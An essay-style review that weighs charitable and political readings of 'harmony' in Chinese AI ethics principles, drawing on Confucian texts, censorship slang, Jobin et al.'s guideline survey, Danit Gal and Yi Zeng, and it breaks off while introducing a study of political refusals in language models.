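# The charitable reading of Chinese harmony in cross-cultural AI ethics

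## Harmony in Chinese thought, politics and AI principles

Harmony (*he* in classical Chinese, *hexie* in modern policy language) is an ideal of well-ordered relations among things that differ. It has a long history in Confucian thought, more recently became a slogan of the Chinese Communist Party, and has appeared in Chinese statements of AI principles since 2019. Readers disagree about what it means in those statements. On the charitable reading, harmony is a sincere ethical idea that outsiders should understand from its own tradition before judging it. On the political reading, harmony in official Chinese texts is part of the party-state's programme of stability and control, and gives officials a respectable name for silencing dissent.

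The choice between the two affects which values AI systems should follow and who gets to decide on them. Leaving harmony off an international list of values may simply be parochial, but including it may lend international standing to a word that many Chinese internet users associate with deleted posts.

Three publications are often used to support the charitable reading. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed AI ethics guidelines from around the world and compared their principles. Danit Gal's 2020 chapter on AI ethics in East Asia is the only one of the three to discuss harmony directly. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and four co-authors, one of whom had led the drafting of a Chinese set of principles, argued in 2020 that misunderstanding between East and West hinders cooperation more than people suppose. None of these authors uses the label "charitable reading", which describes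 a tendency in their work and fits some of them better than others.

### The soup and the minister

Accounts of Confucian harmony usually cite passage 13.23 of the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius and his circle. There Confucius says that the *junzi*, the morally noble person, harmonises (*he*) but does not conform (*tong*), while the petty person does the reverse. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026), a survey of what China's philosophical traditions bring to the debate about AI, quotes the line to show that harmony never meant agreement.

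The saying is too short to explain the difference, but the *Zuozhuan*, an early chronicle, does so in its entry for the twentieth year of Duke Zhao (522 BCE). A ruler remarks that only one of his courtiers, Liangqiu Ju, is in harmony with him. His minister Yan Ying replies that Ju merely conforms. When the ruler asks what the difference is, Yan Ying compares harmony to a stew. Water, fire, meat, salt and sour plum are all different, and the cook balances them, adding what is lacking and toning down what is too strong. Ruler and minister should work the same way. In Yuri Pines's translation, which the history blog Frog in a Well reprints in *Like mixing water with water* (2009), the minister points out what is unacceptable in a plan the ruler likes, and what is acceptable in a plan the ruler has rejected. Ju only echoes the ruler, which is like seasoning water with more water. David Schaberg's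 version, in the same blog's *Mixing water with water* (2013), has "identity" where Pines has "conformity". That wording makes the point a little broader, because it faults sameness even when no one is being servile.

The best-known image of harmony in the tradition is a defence of contradicting one's superior, but the duty to disagree falls on the minister, and its purpose is to improve the ruler's plan. Yan Ying says in the same speech that when ministers correct the ruler in this way, government runs evenly and the people have no "contending" heart. He does not propose to silence ordinary people, but he mentions them only as the ones who stop contending and gives them no part in the argument. The speech therefore offers Confucian backing for frank advice inside a government, but backing for public opposition takes a further argument.

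In the "Tales from Zheng", another early text, the danger is also flattery at court. An adviser predicts the fall of the Zhou royal house because its king has driven out clear-sighted counsellors and prefers men who follow him blindly. In Eric Henry's translation, the adviser then contrasts harmony, which is fruitful, with blind compliance, which is not.

The philosopher Chenyang Li built a general theory on this tradition in *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* (2013). Di Toro reports that Li sees harmony as a process that people must sustain "with creative tension". Li lists its features as heterogeneity, tension, coordination and cooperation, transformation and growth, and renewal. He contrasts it with Pythagoras's mathematical harmony and Plato's pre-set order, both of which he calls "harmony by conformity".

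A review of Li's *The Confucian Philosophy of Harmony* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes harmony as a matter of degree. It is a property of anything made up of two or more interacting parties, usually with conflicting dispositions, such as a person, a family, a society, or the cosmos. The whole is more harmonious the better it reconciles the conflict and creates conditions in which every party can live healthily. The reviewer gives the example of two roommates who both want the living room from eight to ten, one to do research and the other to watch television. It would be a poor sort of harmony if the researcher gave up and watched television too, or if one roommate banished the other to the bedroom. Alternating evenings, with a coin toss for Sunday, would be more harmonious. Li wants people to avoid both surrendering to opponents and going all out to defeat them.

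On this account, suppression is almost by definition a failure of harmony, since the silenced party does not end up in healthy conditions. But Li's theory is a philosopher's reconstruction of what the ideal requires, and it does not bind officials. The roommates can also bargain as equals, while a blogger and a censor cannot. Li is aware of the suspicion, and he and Düring subtitled *Harmony* "Origin of Totalitarianism or Patron of Pluralism". They suggest that modern Western philosophy may have dropped the concept for no good reason.

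### From "harmonious society" to "harmonised"

The recent political use of "harmony" began in September 2004, when the party's Central Committee under Hu Jintao adopted the goal of a "socialist harmonious society". China Media Project's *Harmonious Society*, an entry in a dictionary of party language, explains that two decades of market reform had brought growth but also wide income gaps, trouble in the countryside and rising discontent, and that the party leadership worried about its own legitimacy. The sentence that introduced the goal calls for properly coordinating the interests of different parties, which could almost come from Li, but it ends with maintaining social stability. This is social harmony, meaning orderly relations among people and between people and the state. The related phrase in foreign policy was "harmonious world".

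Censorship continued meanwhile, and internet users began to write that a deleted post had "been harmonised", *bei hexie*. The particle *bei* marks something done to a person, so the joke is that the harmony is imposed by someone else. With different tones and characters, *hexie* means "river crab", and people began using pictures of crabs to refer to censorship. The University of Hong Kong's glossary entry, *river crab 河蟹*, quotes a 2017 BBC News explanation of the usage.

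Nordin and Richaud (2014), in *Subverting official language and discourse in China*, start from the common view that official "harmony" is a feature of propaganda and censorship, and then study how citizens use the term ironically, online and among friends. Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Harmony as Language Policy in China*, give an academic version of the political reading. They write that a classical ideal has become the name of a discourse about the "enforcement of stability and order by the state", and that almost all recent official policies have adopted the motif.

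If nearly every policy used the word "harmony", its appearance in an AI document is weak evidence of fresh ethical thought, and equally weak evidence that the drafters had dissenters in mind. The joke also does not refute the classical idea of harmony. A forum from which censors have removed every objection fails Yan Ying's test, because he compared such uniformity to seasoning water with water.

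Hu's slogan was also past its peak by the time Chinese bodies began issuing AI principles. Di Toro notes that Xi Jinping, whose language is more assertive, uses the word less often, though it remains important in Chinese political discourse.

### Where the word stands in the AI texts

The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* came out on 25 May 2019. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led the work, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter. The fifteen principles are grouped under research and development, use, and governance. Harmony appears in one of them, the governance principle "Harmony and Cooperation", which calls for cooperation across disciplines, sectors, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race" and to share experience of governing AI. It also calls for everyone to face the impact of AI with a philosophy of "Optimizing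 Symbiosis", without specifying who or what is to live in symbiosis.

The harmony principle sets no design rule for programmers and does not address citizens' conduct. The accompanying principles for research and development include respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. Other documents give critics better grounds for arguing that harmony licenses the suppression of dissent.

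Three weeks later, on 17 June 2019, an expert committee on AI governance issued eight Governance Principles for "responsible AI". Harmony comes first here, under the heading "Harmony and friendliness" in the English *Translation* (2019) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The committee asks that AI serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and promote "human-machine harmony", on the premise of safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights.

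The committee did not rank the premises, so each side in the dispute can pick the one it prefers. The meaning of the first premise in English also depends on the translator, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm. The English version on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has "ensuring social security", which an English reader could take to mean pensions. "Societal security" suggests policing and "the safety of society" suggests consumer protection, and the Chinese supports both readings.

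In September 2021 the same committee published more detailed Ethical Norms, which mention harmony twice in their general provisions. Article 1 gives the purpose as promoting "fairness, justice, harmony, and security", in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, 2021). The article does not specify who is to be in harmony with whom. Article 3 refers explicitly to "human-computer harmony and friendliness", just after an instruction to give priority to the public interest. The committee specified no means of enforcement and no penalties.

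By 2025 the word was harder to find. The English version of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) does not mention harmony, though it is written for foreign readers and might be expected to promote harmony among nations. It does include AI for good, respect for national sovereignty, safety, fairness and open cooperation. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), published a month later, is the government's plan for putting AI into nearly every part of the economy. The Chinese original, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), does not use *hexie* either. The closest term is "human-computer symbiosis", which appears in a heading about social governance, and the text below it covers smart cities and online government services. The next item covers public security, early warning and the control of cyberspace.

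Harmony has a small place in the rules for ethics review of AI projects that ten government bodies issued in April 2026. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), Article 1 lists it among the aims, with fairness, justice and safety. The earlier draft also had it there, and CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* translates it as an adjective, in "harmonious" innovation. Harmony is not among the principles in Article 3 or the six groups of criteria in Article 15, which run from human well-being to privacy, so a review committee can approve or refuse a project without considering whether it is harmonious.

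The same rules do contain provisions that bear on dissent, including coverage of work that may pose risks to public order. Geopolitechs reports that projects affecting public opinion must go to a government-led panel of experts. According to CSET's summary of the draft, part of the reviewers' job is to confirm that a technology does not undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". These clauses give stronger grounds for concern about political control than one noun in Article 1 does.

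### Harmony between whom?

These texts run together at least three uses of the word, and an argument about one of them often fails for the others.

Human–machine harmony is the idea that people and AI systems should coexist and develop together without conflict. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song traces it to a view broadly shared by Confucians, Daoists and Buddhists, that humans are part of nature and not supreme within it. She reports that some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AI systems as possible companions or friends. She adds that AI is not a natural development, and that many Chinese philosophers want respect for natural ways of life to guide and sometimes restrain it.

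The official version is more one-sided. The 2021 committee wanted AI "always under human control", with people free to end its operation at any time. There may be excellent reasons for that, but it seems hard to reconcile with *Analects* 13.23, which Di Toro cites as support for human–computer harmony. A machine that always does as its user wishes resembles Ju, the courtier who agrees with everything. To express the classical idea, the drafters would have had to say when a machine should contradict its user.

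The worry about dissent comes from the use of "harmony" to mean social harmony, which is also the sense the AI texts define least. The most likely places to find it are the lists in the 2021 norms and the 2026 rules. Those lists don't explain their terms, so readers can interpret the word only from its neighbours and the history since 2004.

Harmony can also be among nations or ethical traditions, as in the Beijing principle on cooperation. Li, in *The Confucian Ideal of Harmony* (2006), defends this use by appealing to value pluralism, the view that there are many genuine values and no single scale for ranking them. Song, whom Di Toro quotes, says that taking harmony as a basic value for AI ethics would require people to "temper our urge to dismiss and denigrate values" unlike their own.

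That is sensible advice to foreign readers of Chinese documents. It does not entitle a government to demand silence from its own citizens, who belong to the tradition as much as the party does and may prefer Yan Ying's version of it. A critic can also be right about *bei hexie* without refuting anyone's hopes for harmony between robots and people. The reviewer of Li's book doubted that harmony in a person, a family, a nation and the cosmos could all be worth promoting for the same reason, and judged the concept "too inclusive to instantiate one unifying value". If that is correct, each use of the concept needs its own defence, and a defence of harmony between traditions does not carry over to harmony between a state and its critics.

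## Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's survey of AI guidelines

A reader who sees "harmony" in a Chinese list of AI principles may worry less about it if the rest of the list resembles what Western bodies ask for. People often cite a survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, three researchers at ETH Zurich, to support the idea that Chinese and Western principles agree. It first circulated as a preprint titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in September 2019 as *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*.

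### Eleven principles in 84 documents

The survey is a scoping review, meaning that it maps the existing documents on a subject, in this case non-binding guidance on ethical AI such as company principles, government reports and professional codes. No database of these documents existed, so Jobin and colleagues took 27 from four web pages that collect links, found 28 more by searching Google for six English phrases such as "AI principles", followed citations to another 17, and added 12 recent ones by hand.

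They then coded the texts, which means attaching short labels to the relevant passages and sorting the labels into themes. One researcher attached 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Guided by the existing literature on ethics, two researchers grouped these into thirteen categories, which were then merged into eleven.

Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Beneficence (doing good) appeared in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, trust in 28, sustainability in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. No principle appeared in every document. The "global convergence" the survey is known for refers to the first five principles, which each appeared in more than half of the documents.

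The abstract reports "substantive divergence" alongside this convergence. The documents differ on what each of the eleven principles means, why it matters, whom and what it applies to, and how to put it into practice. Some issuers want transparency to reduce harm, others for legal reasons or to win trust, and a few connect it with democracy. They also differ on whether developers should disclose their source code, the limits of their systems or their investments. Data protection offices tend to propose audits, while companies prefer technical solutions. Some issuers hold developers responsible, others the whole industry, and one would hold AI itself accountable in a human-like way.

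The figure of 73 out of 84 therefore counts the documents that raise the subject of transparency. It does not measure how many of the issuers would accept the same rule.

### No documents from mainland China

The preprint lists 20 documents from the USA, 14 from the UK and 4 from Japan. The journal version moves one document from the UK to the USA, so the USA has 21 and the UK has 13. Neither version lists any from mainland China. India, Singapore and South Korea have one each. Chinese experts may have contributed to some of the documents classed as international, but no Chinese organisation appears among the issuers.

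Jobin and colleagues considered only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, the languages they spoke, and they stopped adding documents on 23 April 2019. The Beijing AI Principles came out on 25 May, two days after the journal received the manuscript, and the Governance Principles followed in June. The Beijing principles also appeared in English, so the language limit would not have excluded them, but the cutoff date did. The article came out in September, so a reader could easily assume that it covered both sets of principles.

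The researchers acknowledged the tilt towards rich countries. Jobin told Science|Business, in *Who should write the rules for AI?* (2019), that "the global south is missing in the landscape". In the journal article, they warn against sacrificing cultural and moral pluralism to reach agreement. They name Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia as underrepresented, but don't mention the absence of China.

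The following year, two of the three researchers extended the search to 1 March 2020 in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe (Ienca and Vayena, 2020). They reached 116 documents, including three from China, which they listed among the "previously unrepresented countries". They added Spanish and Dutch to their search languages, but not Chinese. The ranking of principles barely changed, with transparency still first (101 documents) and solidarity still last (10).

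### Coding the Beijing AI Principles

The survey's categories and their codes are public, so anyone can apply them to the Beijing AI Principles. The table shows one way to do this. Names in quotation marks refer to individual Beijing principles.

| Survey category | Some of its codes | What would count in the Beijing AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | explainability, disclosure | more transparent and explainable systems ("Be Ethical") |
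| Justice and fairness | non-discrimination, diversity, access | less bias ("Be Ethical"); "Be Diverse and Inclusive" |
| Non-maleficence | harm, safety, security | "Control Risks"; no use of AI to harm people ("For Humanity") |
| Responsibility | accountability, liability | "Be Responsible" |
| Privacy | personal information | respect for privacy ("For Humanity") |
| Beneficence | well-being, common good, peace | "Do Good" |
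| Freedom and autonomy | consent, choice, liberty | respect for freedom and autonomy ("For Humanity"); "Informed-consent" |
| Trust | trust | trustworthy systems ("Be Ethical") |
| Sustainability | environment, energy | sustainable development ("Do Good") |
| Dignity | dignity | respect for dignity ("For Humanity") |
| Solidarity | social security, cohesion | perhaps caution over jobs ("Optimizing Employment") |

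The document easily fills ten of the eleven categories, even without "Harmony and Cooperation". If it had come out about a month earlier, it would have strengthened the case for convergence.

The survey's coding would split the harmony principle into separate themes. The principle warns against a malicious AI race, and the preprint's full list of themes includes "arms race" among the risks of AI. The principle also calls for cooperation across sectors and regions, which fits "stakeholder involvement and partnerships", a theme the researchers filed under ways of putting ethics into practice. The survey would therefore record both of the principle's concrete requests, but neither as an ethical principle. No code matches the word "harmony" or the phrase "Optimizing Symbiosis".

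A coder who wanted to fit harmony into the survey's categories would probably choose solidarity, because "cohesion" is one of its codes. But the surveyed documents mostly use solidarity to discuss the labour market, safety nets and sharing the gains from AI. In the follow-up, solidarity was also more common in documents from Council of Europe countries than in those from elsewhere, so it is a poor match for a Confucian ideal. The coder could instead choose beneficence, whose code "peace" would suit harmony among nations, or justice, whose code "plurality" is closest to Yan Ying's image of harmony as a stew of different ingredients. "Cohesion" suits social harmony, the sense that worries critics. So the coder would first have to decide what harmony means, which is the point in dispute between the charitable and the political reading.

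The first round of labelling was open-ended, so a large number of Chinese documents might have produced a twelfth category. The follow-up was less likely to reveal a new category because Ienca and Vayena sorted their new material into categories they had fixed beforehand. They report that everything fitted. They also ran an automated search in which one matching word was enough for a document to count. Unless the search matched whole words only, it would have counted "harmony" as an instance of "harm".

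The categories are also broad enough to hide differences that matter for dissent. "Freedom and autonomy" covers freedom of expression, informed consent and the freedom to use a preferred platform, so a document that requires consent forms counts the same as one that defends free speech. "Non-maleficence" includes "security", so the Governance Principles' premise of safeguarding societal security would count as agreement about avoiding harm, whether the committee was thinking of faulty products or policing.

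### From "convergence" to an overlap with China

Later writers tend to repeat the first half of the survey's result. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines* (2021) cites it as showing "a large degree of convergence" in the principles behind guidance documents. That summary is accurate but incomplete, and the passage is not about China. But a reader who remembers "global convergence" and then finds privacy, fairness and transparency in the Beijing principles can easily credit the survey with showing that Chinese and Western principles overlap. The finding is attractive to cite for anyone who agrees with ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues that East and West misunderstand each other.

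The table shows an overlap in vocabulary, but the evidence for it comes from the Beijing document. The survey supplies only the Western side of the comparison, with a few documents from other parts of Asia. The two sides are also not independent. Yi Zeng, the lead drafter in Beijing, had co-written a 2018 paper on linking AI principles, which Jobin and colleagues cite, so he knew what other bodies had published. The shared wording may reflect shared conviction, or the drafters may have wanted foreigners to recognise their document. The 2020 follow-up is a better source for a writer who needs a survey that includes Chinese documents, though it has only three out of 116.

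*Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey for nearly the opposite conclusion, crediting it with revealing that fairness metrics mostly encode Western liberal assumptions and so fail in places that put "communal harmony" first. The survey does not analyze fairness metrics or discuss harmony. Its closest term is "harmonization", which refers to aligning ethics codes and technical standards.

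### What users choose and what experts mean

Guidelines record what organisations choose to publish, and the public may have other priorities. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) with 829 people recruited online (246 in the USA, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia). Each participant imagined dealing with AI in one of three settings: medical treatment, a bank loan or education. They then chose between two AI systems eleven times, and each system had four ethical features drawn at random from the eleven principles in Jobin, Ienca and Vayena's survey. The researchers used these choices to estimate how strongly each feature attracted people relative to solidarity, which was set at zero.

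Over the whole sample, privacy had the most influence (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Sustainability scored no higher than solidarity. In China, justice and fairness came first (0.141) and transparency second (0.126), while privacy (0.076) ranked below responsibility and trust as well. Privacy scored 0.229 in Germany and 0.372 in Australia. Freedom and autonomy scored lowest in China, slightly below zero but within the margin of error.

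The Chinese scores were lower than the overall ones for nine of the eleven principles, and the other two hardly mattered to anybody. Less consistent choosing would produce the same pattern, since it pulls every estimate towards zero, so the lower scores are not enough to conclude that Chinese users care less about privacy and freedom. Carroll and colleagues found that the countries differed in their preferences, in their consistency or in both, and a more flexible model did not improve the fit. Chinese participants were also more likely to belong to the largest group of respondents, 47% of the total, whose choices followed almost no pattern apart from a mild preference for responsibility. The researchers suggest that this group may trust institutions to look after ethics, but some of its members may have clicked through the survey without much thought.

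The ranking of preferences within China is safer to use than the size of the gaps between countries, and it gives some support to convergence. Chinese participants most favoured the two features that the guidelines mention most often, and privacy came fifth in both rankings. The exception is non-maleficence, which is joint third in the guidelines but came seventh among Chinese participants (0.039). The experiment can't show whether Chinese users value harmony, because its options came from the survey and harmony was not among them. Participants also chose as consumers, and someone who cares little about autonomy when applying for a loan may care a great deal about it when a post is deleted.

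In their August 2026 study, Oguine and colleagues take up the survey's other finding, that shared words have different meanings. They interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, New Zealand, Mexico and France, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked each expert to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context".

The experts used the terms privacy, transparency and fairness, but understood them differently from how they were intended. Several treated privacy as something that families or communities hold together, and one participant said of Māori culture that "we talk about us, rather than I". Transparency meant being able to question a system and trust the answer. Farmers, for example, grew uneasy about sharing data when nobody could explain how an AI had predicted rain. One expert said that a system nobody can access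 should not be called fair. Oguine and colleagues call the difference between the intended and the local meaning a "translation gap".

The wording of the question encouraged cultural answers, and different wording might have produced more agreement. The sample is small, nobody in it was based in China, and the researchers say their findings are not meant to generalise. Still, the interviews show how a count like the survey's could be correct even if the people behind the documents meant different things by "privacy".

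That possibility doesn't favour the charitable reading in particular. If local meaning matters, outsiders should ask what Chinese drafters mean by harmony before condemning it, but they should be equally slow to assume that "freedom" in the same document means what it would in a Canadian one. Oguine and colleagues leave for future work how to balance local interpretations against shared commitments to human rights, which is the most important question for a critic who suspects that harmony is used to excuse censorship.

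## Danit Gal's account of harmony and the political reading

The survey by Jobin and colleagues has no obvious category for harmony, so it cannot show what Chinese drafters meant by the word. Danit Gal, a technology policy researcher then at Keio University in Japan, addressed the subject directly.

### From tool to partner

In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (2019), published as a chapter in an Oxford handbook in 2020, Gal asks whether people in South Korea, China and Japan see AI and robots as tools or as partners. Roughly, a tool serves its owner and is owed nothing, while a partner is more like a colleague or a friend. Gal places each country on a range between the two, using evidence from government policy, academic thought and local practice, and popular culture.

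South Korea is at the tool end. Heath (2020), in a summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, attributes this to a "clear human-over-machine hierarchy" in Korean policy. A university code from 2018 requires AI to follow explicit and implicit human intentions. If several people are involved, it should follow the one with the highest priority or the closest relationship. Gal points out that such a rule could entrench existing power structures. The hierarchy is looser in Korean television dramas, which often cast robots as relatives, friends or lovers.

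Japan is at the partner end. Its official principles have been moving towards treating machines as tools, partly to stay in line with international discussion, but its society seeks out machines that behave like companions. Some owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, have held religious rites for it when it broke down. Gal connects this with the Shinto belief that spirits can dwell in objects and with Buddhist ideas about the nature of inanimate things.

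In China, the government and companies mostly treat AI as a tool, while scholars and popular culture show strong interest in AI as a partner. Gal's examples include XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with over 660 million users, many of whom see it as a friend or love interest, and Xian'er, a robot monk with more than a million followers on social media. Follower counts are weak evidence of what people think a robot is, since someone can follow a robot monk just for amusement.

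In all three countries, policy treats AI more as a tool than popular culture does. Chinese officials who use the phrase "human-machine harmony" mostly want tools, even though the phrase suggests partnership. The more developed idea of partnership comes from scholars, above all Yi Zeng.

### Yi Zeng's harmonious AI

Before drafting the Beijing AI Principles, Zeng led work on the more unusual Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018. According to Heath, their aim is harmony between humans and machines through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. They propose that AI should have privacy and that humans should not show bias against it.

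In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared the harmonious principles with 26 other lists, including those of Google, OpenAI and Britain's House of Lords. They counted how many of ten general topics each list covered. The harmonious principles covered eight, without much detail. They concluded that most lists were too centred on humans, and recommended "harmonious" design that treats people and future AI alike as "cognitive living systems".

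Zeng later took this further in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023), which concerns AI that equals or surpasses humans. Zeng, Lu and Sun regard such AI as alive. Under these principles, humans should not do to it what they would not want done to themselves, a rule with a Confucian precedent. They should respect an AI's privacy as long as it poses no actual challenge to human safety, and should not threaten the survival of AI as a group for humanity's overall benefit unless there is an extreme existential risk. AI should obey the law, avoid harming people and respect their choices. When interests conflict, both sides should reconcile them through empathy and altruism. AI systems should also help draft the laws they will live under.

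The charitable reading is most convincing for these principles, because they pursue an odd and demanding idea much further than a slogan would require. It is hard to see what a censor would gain from their clause on the privacy of a superintelligence. The principles also fit badly with the human control required in the 2021 Ethical Norms, to which Zeng also contributed.

In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from 2020 on the German Ethics Council's website, Zeng also objects to delivery algorithms that push riders to break traffic rules and risk their lives. Zeng criticises facial and emotion recognition in classrooms too, in China as well as in America and the EU. The slides trace harmony to Confucius, and in them Zeng urges the audience, "Be in Harmony, yet be different!"

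But the same slides list harmony between humans and AI alongside harmony among "self, family, governments" and among races and countries. Zeng sees these as applications of a single ideal, so a reader who follows Zeng has no reason to treat human–machine harmony as a technical notion separate from politics.

### A difference that translation will not remove

Gal returned to the subject in a 2020 essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Drawing on Zeng, Gal explains the Beijing principles' phrase "optimising symbiosis" as the idea that all life forms evolve in harmony rather than in competition. Gal finds that the Chinese principles mostly match international ones, but calls the official vision of human–machine harmony unique for its attention to how humans and AI shape each other. Gal also considers the use of harmony in ethics "unique to China".

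This makes Gal hard to cite in support of the view that differences between East and West are mostly misunderstandings. Zeng wants humans to respect the privacy of advanced AI. The engineers' association IEEE, in a passage that Zeng and colleagues quote, said that AI should, for the foreseeable future, "always be subordinate to human judgment and control". A better translation would clarify that disagreement and might intensify it.

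"Unique to China" is probably too strong, though. Zeng puts Confucian harmony alongside the Japanese ideal of *wa* and the African philosophy of ubuntu, which holds that a person is a person through others. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence has imagined AI as a "quasi-member of society". On control, the 2021 norms, written by a Chinese committee, are closer to the IEEE's position than to Zeng's 2023 principles. So there is disagreement about partnership within China as well as between China and other countries.

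Some scholars want other countries to adopt harmony too. Di Toro reports that Song Bing proposes two foundational values for AI ethics, harmony and the Buddhist value of compassion. Song thinks such values should apply to all of humanity and to other beings, perhaps including conscious machines. Liu Jeeloo, whom Di Toro also discusses, argues that Confucian harmony would let AI and robots keep the ethical diversity found among people, so developers would not have to give every system the same morality.

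Di Toro adds that harmony requires self-discipline and a capacity to sacrifice one's own interests for righteousness or the collective benefit. That may be good advice between two friends, but in a state someone has to decide what the collective benefit is, and the person making the sacrifice may not be the one who decides.

### Harmony before conflict

Heath reports that Gal's chapter highlights four "unique Chinese characteristics" in a national textbook on engineering ethics: responsibility comes before freedom, obligation before rights, the group before the individual, and "harmony precedes conflict".

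These are rules for people, and they rank harmony above conflict. In Yan Ying's stew, by contrast, disagreement is one of the ingredients. If an engineer finds a dangerous fault in a popular product, the engineer could argue for speaking up because responsibility comes first, while a manager could argue for silence because harmony precedes conflict, and the textbook's four rankings provide no way to decide between them.

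Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, come closer to the manager's version. They compare the Governance Principles with the requirements of a European Union expert group and describe harmony as a balance reached through "the control of extreme passions to avoid conflicts". They use this to explain why the Chinese text encourages good conduct, while the European one sets limits to protect individuals from harm.

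Fung and Etienne are sympathetic to the Chinese approach, but their account gives a critic more to worry about than Gal's does. They write that a Confucian society does not tolerate disinformation because people there see it as a source of discord. If false reports are banned because they cause discord, it may seem that an accurate report of a scandal should be banned too, since it can cause just as much. A defender of the ban would need a separate argument for protecting true statements and an independent way of establishing which statements are true.

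Their appeal to Confucian culture also explains less than it seems to. They connect China's high trust in government with Confucian tradition, but note that trust is relatively low in Japan, which has a similar Buddhist and Confucian heritage. Chenyang Li draws on the same tradition but reaches a different ideal, in which harmony includes tension. Readers who want to respect Chinese thought still have to choose between these versions of it.

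### The reading from Berlin

*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), from MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, gives the political reading of the same documents. MERICS's analysts read the Governance Principles alongside the State Council's 2017 plan for AI, which calls for stronger "public opinion guidance", the party's term for steering what people read and say. Based on this comparison, the analysts suggest that human–machine harmony "may indicate" an intention to prepare society for more monitoring and governance through AI.

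The hedge is appropriate because the inference is weak. Two bodies issued the documents two years apart, and a phrase used by one does not establish what the other meant. The analysts drop the hedge later, when they advise European governments, and write that concepts like harmony "are part of a political project" to secure the regime's stability and promote its interests abroad.

MERICS has better evidence for its general concern than for its reading of "harmony". The 2017 plan refers to using AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes". In a 2018 white paper, a government-affiliated institute recommended using AI to automate censorship and monitor public opinion. Neither passage relies on the concept of harmony, and together they show official interest in AI as a means of political control more plainly than any interpretation of "human-machine harmony" could.

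Readers who quote the analysts for the political reading should also include their concession that it would be wrong to see all Chinese academic research and collaboration as driven by the state's aims. The analysts credit scholars with a "genuine aspiration" to make AI benefit humanity, and they describe Zeng's harmonious principles as an approach from traditional philosophy.

Still, the scholars and the state are hard to separate. Zeng sat on the expert committee under the science ministry that issued the Governance Principles, and one of the ministry's research centres supported the 2018 paper that recommended harmonious design. These ties do not make Zeng insincere, but even a drafter acting in good faith cannot determine how officials will use the draft.

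### Core socialist values in binding rules

Gal wrote for Nesta that harmony had "not yet moved beyond discussions" to a practical role. This is still largely true of human–machine harmony, because the 2026 rules on ethics review do not make it a criterion. But harmony has gained legal force in another way.

In 2012 the party adopted twelve "core socialist values". Harmony is one of the four values for the nation, along with prosperity, democracy and civility. The values for society are freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law, and those for individuals are patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The list also appears in Gal's chapter. In Heath's summary, the head of the technology company Baidu urged China in 2019 to share with the world "Chinese wisdom" on AI ethics, including the twelve values.

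Since August 2023, Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI has required services such as chatbots to uphold core socialist values (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability". Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator before release. Providers had filed 663 models by 1 December 2025, according to *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

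Chinese law now obliges AI to be harmonious, but the same clause also obliges it to uphold freedom and democracy. The party decides what all twelve words require, which matters more than whether any one of them is on the list. If the party removed harmony from the list, Article 4 would still ban content that undermines social stability.

Enforcement gives a better idea of what the clause means in practice. Pan and Xu cite a report that the regulator's audits focused on how models answer politically sensitive questions. After a 2025 campaign, the regulator named companies that had become more accurate at blocking political and pornographic material.

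*Adversarial Alignment* (2026) includes its own version of the requirement in a prompt, which describes a model that understands core socialist values, always adheres "to the Chinese position" and is full of love for its motherland. The prompt is for research and has no legal standing, but a model that followed it would be like Ju, Yan Ying's agreeable courtier.

Even if Gal describes Zeng's hopes fairly and Zeng holds them sincerely, an account of the relation between people and machines does not address the worry about dissent, which concerns the relation between citizens and the state. A chatbot could be a considerate partner to its user, with privacy respected on both sides, and still refuse to tell that user about a protest.

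### What the models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu measured the refusals by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from China and five from the United States. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

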